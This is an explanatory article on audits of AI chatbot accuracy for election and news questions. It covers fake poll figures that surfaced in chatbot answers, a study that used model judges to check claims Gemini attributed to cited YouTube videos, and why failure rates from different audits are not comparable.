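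The NPR story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, which lets programs send questions directly to the model, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

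Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a developer interface can leave out instructions or notices that a voter would see on the website. But if the web results were comparable, the difference between interfaces can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Publishing its error rate on the same questions for each interface would show how much the difference matters. Microsoft's reply raises another problem, because the figure of one wrong answer in four describes Copilot before the claimed improvements. Confirming those improvements would require asking the same questions again.

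### When the evidence is false

The same project found invented poll results in chatbots' answers, an error that few judges could have caught. On 20 October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing survey results. Several poll aggregators, including that of The New York Times, had published its figures. According to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026), the figures had also appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races.

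A judge who had checked those answers against the web a few days earlier would probably have found support for them. The aggregator FiftyPlusOne exposed the firm by investigating its raw data and asking it for comment. Journalists can also gather evidence that isn't online yet, while a model judge with a search tool depends on what others have published. But each of the EBU's journalists had about ten answers to rate, and nobody could investigate every poll or quotation that way.

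### Claims that cite a video

Model judges are better suited to large audits. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, published in April 2026, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used three to check answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited YouTube videos. They took 2,109 questions on medicine, economics and general knowledge from existing collections and told Gemini to support its claims with videos. They read the citations from the data returned with each answer. After they removed very short claims and those citing more than one video, 11,943 claims remained.

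Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 judged each claim using the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. They could look at the rest of Gemini's answer only to work out what words such as "it" referred to. The codebook, or set of labelling rules, had seven labels:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The claim is a fair summary of the video or follows from it |
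| Contradicted | The video states the opposite |
| Overstated | The claim exaggerates how certain or general something is |
| Understated | The claim plays down what the video reports |
| Unverifiable | The claim adds a specific detail, such as a number or name, that isn't in the evidence |
| Temporal mismatch | The claim refers to events after the video's upload date |
| Emotion distortion | The claim takes sarcasm or irony literally |

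All the labels except "supported" count as unsupported, even if the claim is true.

The judges disagreed most about overstatement. For general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 found about three times as many unsupported claims as the other two judges. The last column below shows the rate without claims labelled "overstated".

| Judge, general-knowledge claims | Unsupported | Share of these labelled overstated | Unsupported for other reasons |
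|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 60.3% | 7.4% |

Most of the gap disappears when that label is left out. The comparison is rough because each claim gets only one label, and without that label a judge might have put some of these claims in another category. One video said that about 40% of cases of retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, result from a faulty gene that can be inherited or acquired. Gemini's answer attributed all of that 40% to a mutation inherited from a parent. Two judges labelled this claim overstated, while Grok labelled it unverifiable.

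### Two annotators and three model judges

Two people also checked the verdicts. They first labelled the same 49 claims, agreeing on 87.8% of them, and then labelled separate claims. The table compares the model judges' verdicts with each person's on whether a claim was supported.

| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
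| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that annotator 1 accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to the model being stricter about overstatement. Grok made the opposite mistake more often, accepting 14 claims that annotator 1 rejected. The two annotators judged different samples, so harder claims in annotator 1's sample could also explain why every judge agreed less with annotator 1.

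Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that annotator 2 found, but the sample contained only about 50 claims that Gemini had passed. The researchers had chosen the sample so that Gemini had rejected about half of the claims, whereas it rejected only about 5% of the full set. Finding no errors among 50 passed claims is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. If that rate held for all the claims Gemini passed, the true unsupported rate would be about 10%, roughly twice Gemini's own figure.

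The evidence was also incomplete, because a transcript leaves out whatever appears only on screen. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the video itself for 997 claims, about half of which had been judged unsupported. About 125 more claims then counted as supported, roughly a quarter of those previously judged unsupported.

### Local contests and other rare topics

None of the headline rates from these audits is specific to rare topics. The EBU and BBC chose stories that many broadcasters had covered, and NewsGuard usually includes a false claim only after it has attracted attention. The video audit includes some obscure subjects, such as nail-patella syndrome, but doesn't group its results by topic popularity.

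Some of the broadcasters also asked the chatbots about local and national issues, but the headline figures exclude those answers. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity altered a union leader's words and gave two other quotations that the BBC couldn't find. A local journalist is a good judge of such an answer, but only some of the broadcasters collected these extra answers, and 353 are too few to measure how accuracy changes with the rarity of the topic.

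The voting audit comes closer, because one state's registration rules are local and can change. Still, its 63 races were among the most closely watched in the country. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that users were far more likely to want Claude's help weighing options or choosing how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. The audit didn't select any of those contests, so it can't show how accurate chatbots were where voters relied on them most.

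### Why the error rates can't be ranked

Other audits before the midterms produced very different figures. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, tested six models. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on various subjects, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
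|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Any significant issue in an answer | 45% |
| | Significant accuracy issue, including misquotation | 20% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Repeating a false claim | 35% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, election answers | Fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| ISD, September 2026, general questions in English | Incomplete, unclear, outdated or inaccurate answer | 29% |
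| | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026, voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Video audit, April 2026 | Claim not supported by the cited video | 3.7% to 18.7% |

Changing the definition of failure can change the failure rate by a factor of two or more, even for the same answers. The choice of questions also affects the rate. ISD says it chose its ten states partly for recent changes to election rules or continuing legal disputes, so a chatbot with outdated information would do worse there than in states where little had changed.

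The video audit's rates look low partly because they count claims, while the others count whole answers. It averaged about six claims per question. If 5% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is:

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26

News coverage may also report only the worst product's error rate. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates "as high as 48 percent". That figure is the top of a range, so comparing it with the nonprofit's average of 13.9% would be misleading.

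Judges also differ in which errors they can notice. Journalists who follow a story may spot an outdated answer that crowdworkers would miss, and a model judge may miss it too if its search returns an old page. Users are even less reliable at spotting errors, as those who chatted with GPT-4 in the WikiChat study showed. A chatbot that makes many mistakes can therefore still have a low measured error rate if its judges miss most of them.

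Comparing products within one audit is safer than comparing products across audits, because all the products get the same questions and are judged by the same rules. Auditors should still test them at about the same time and through the interface that the public uses.
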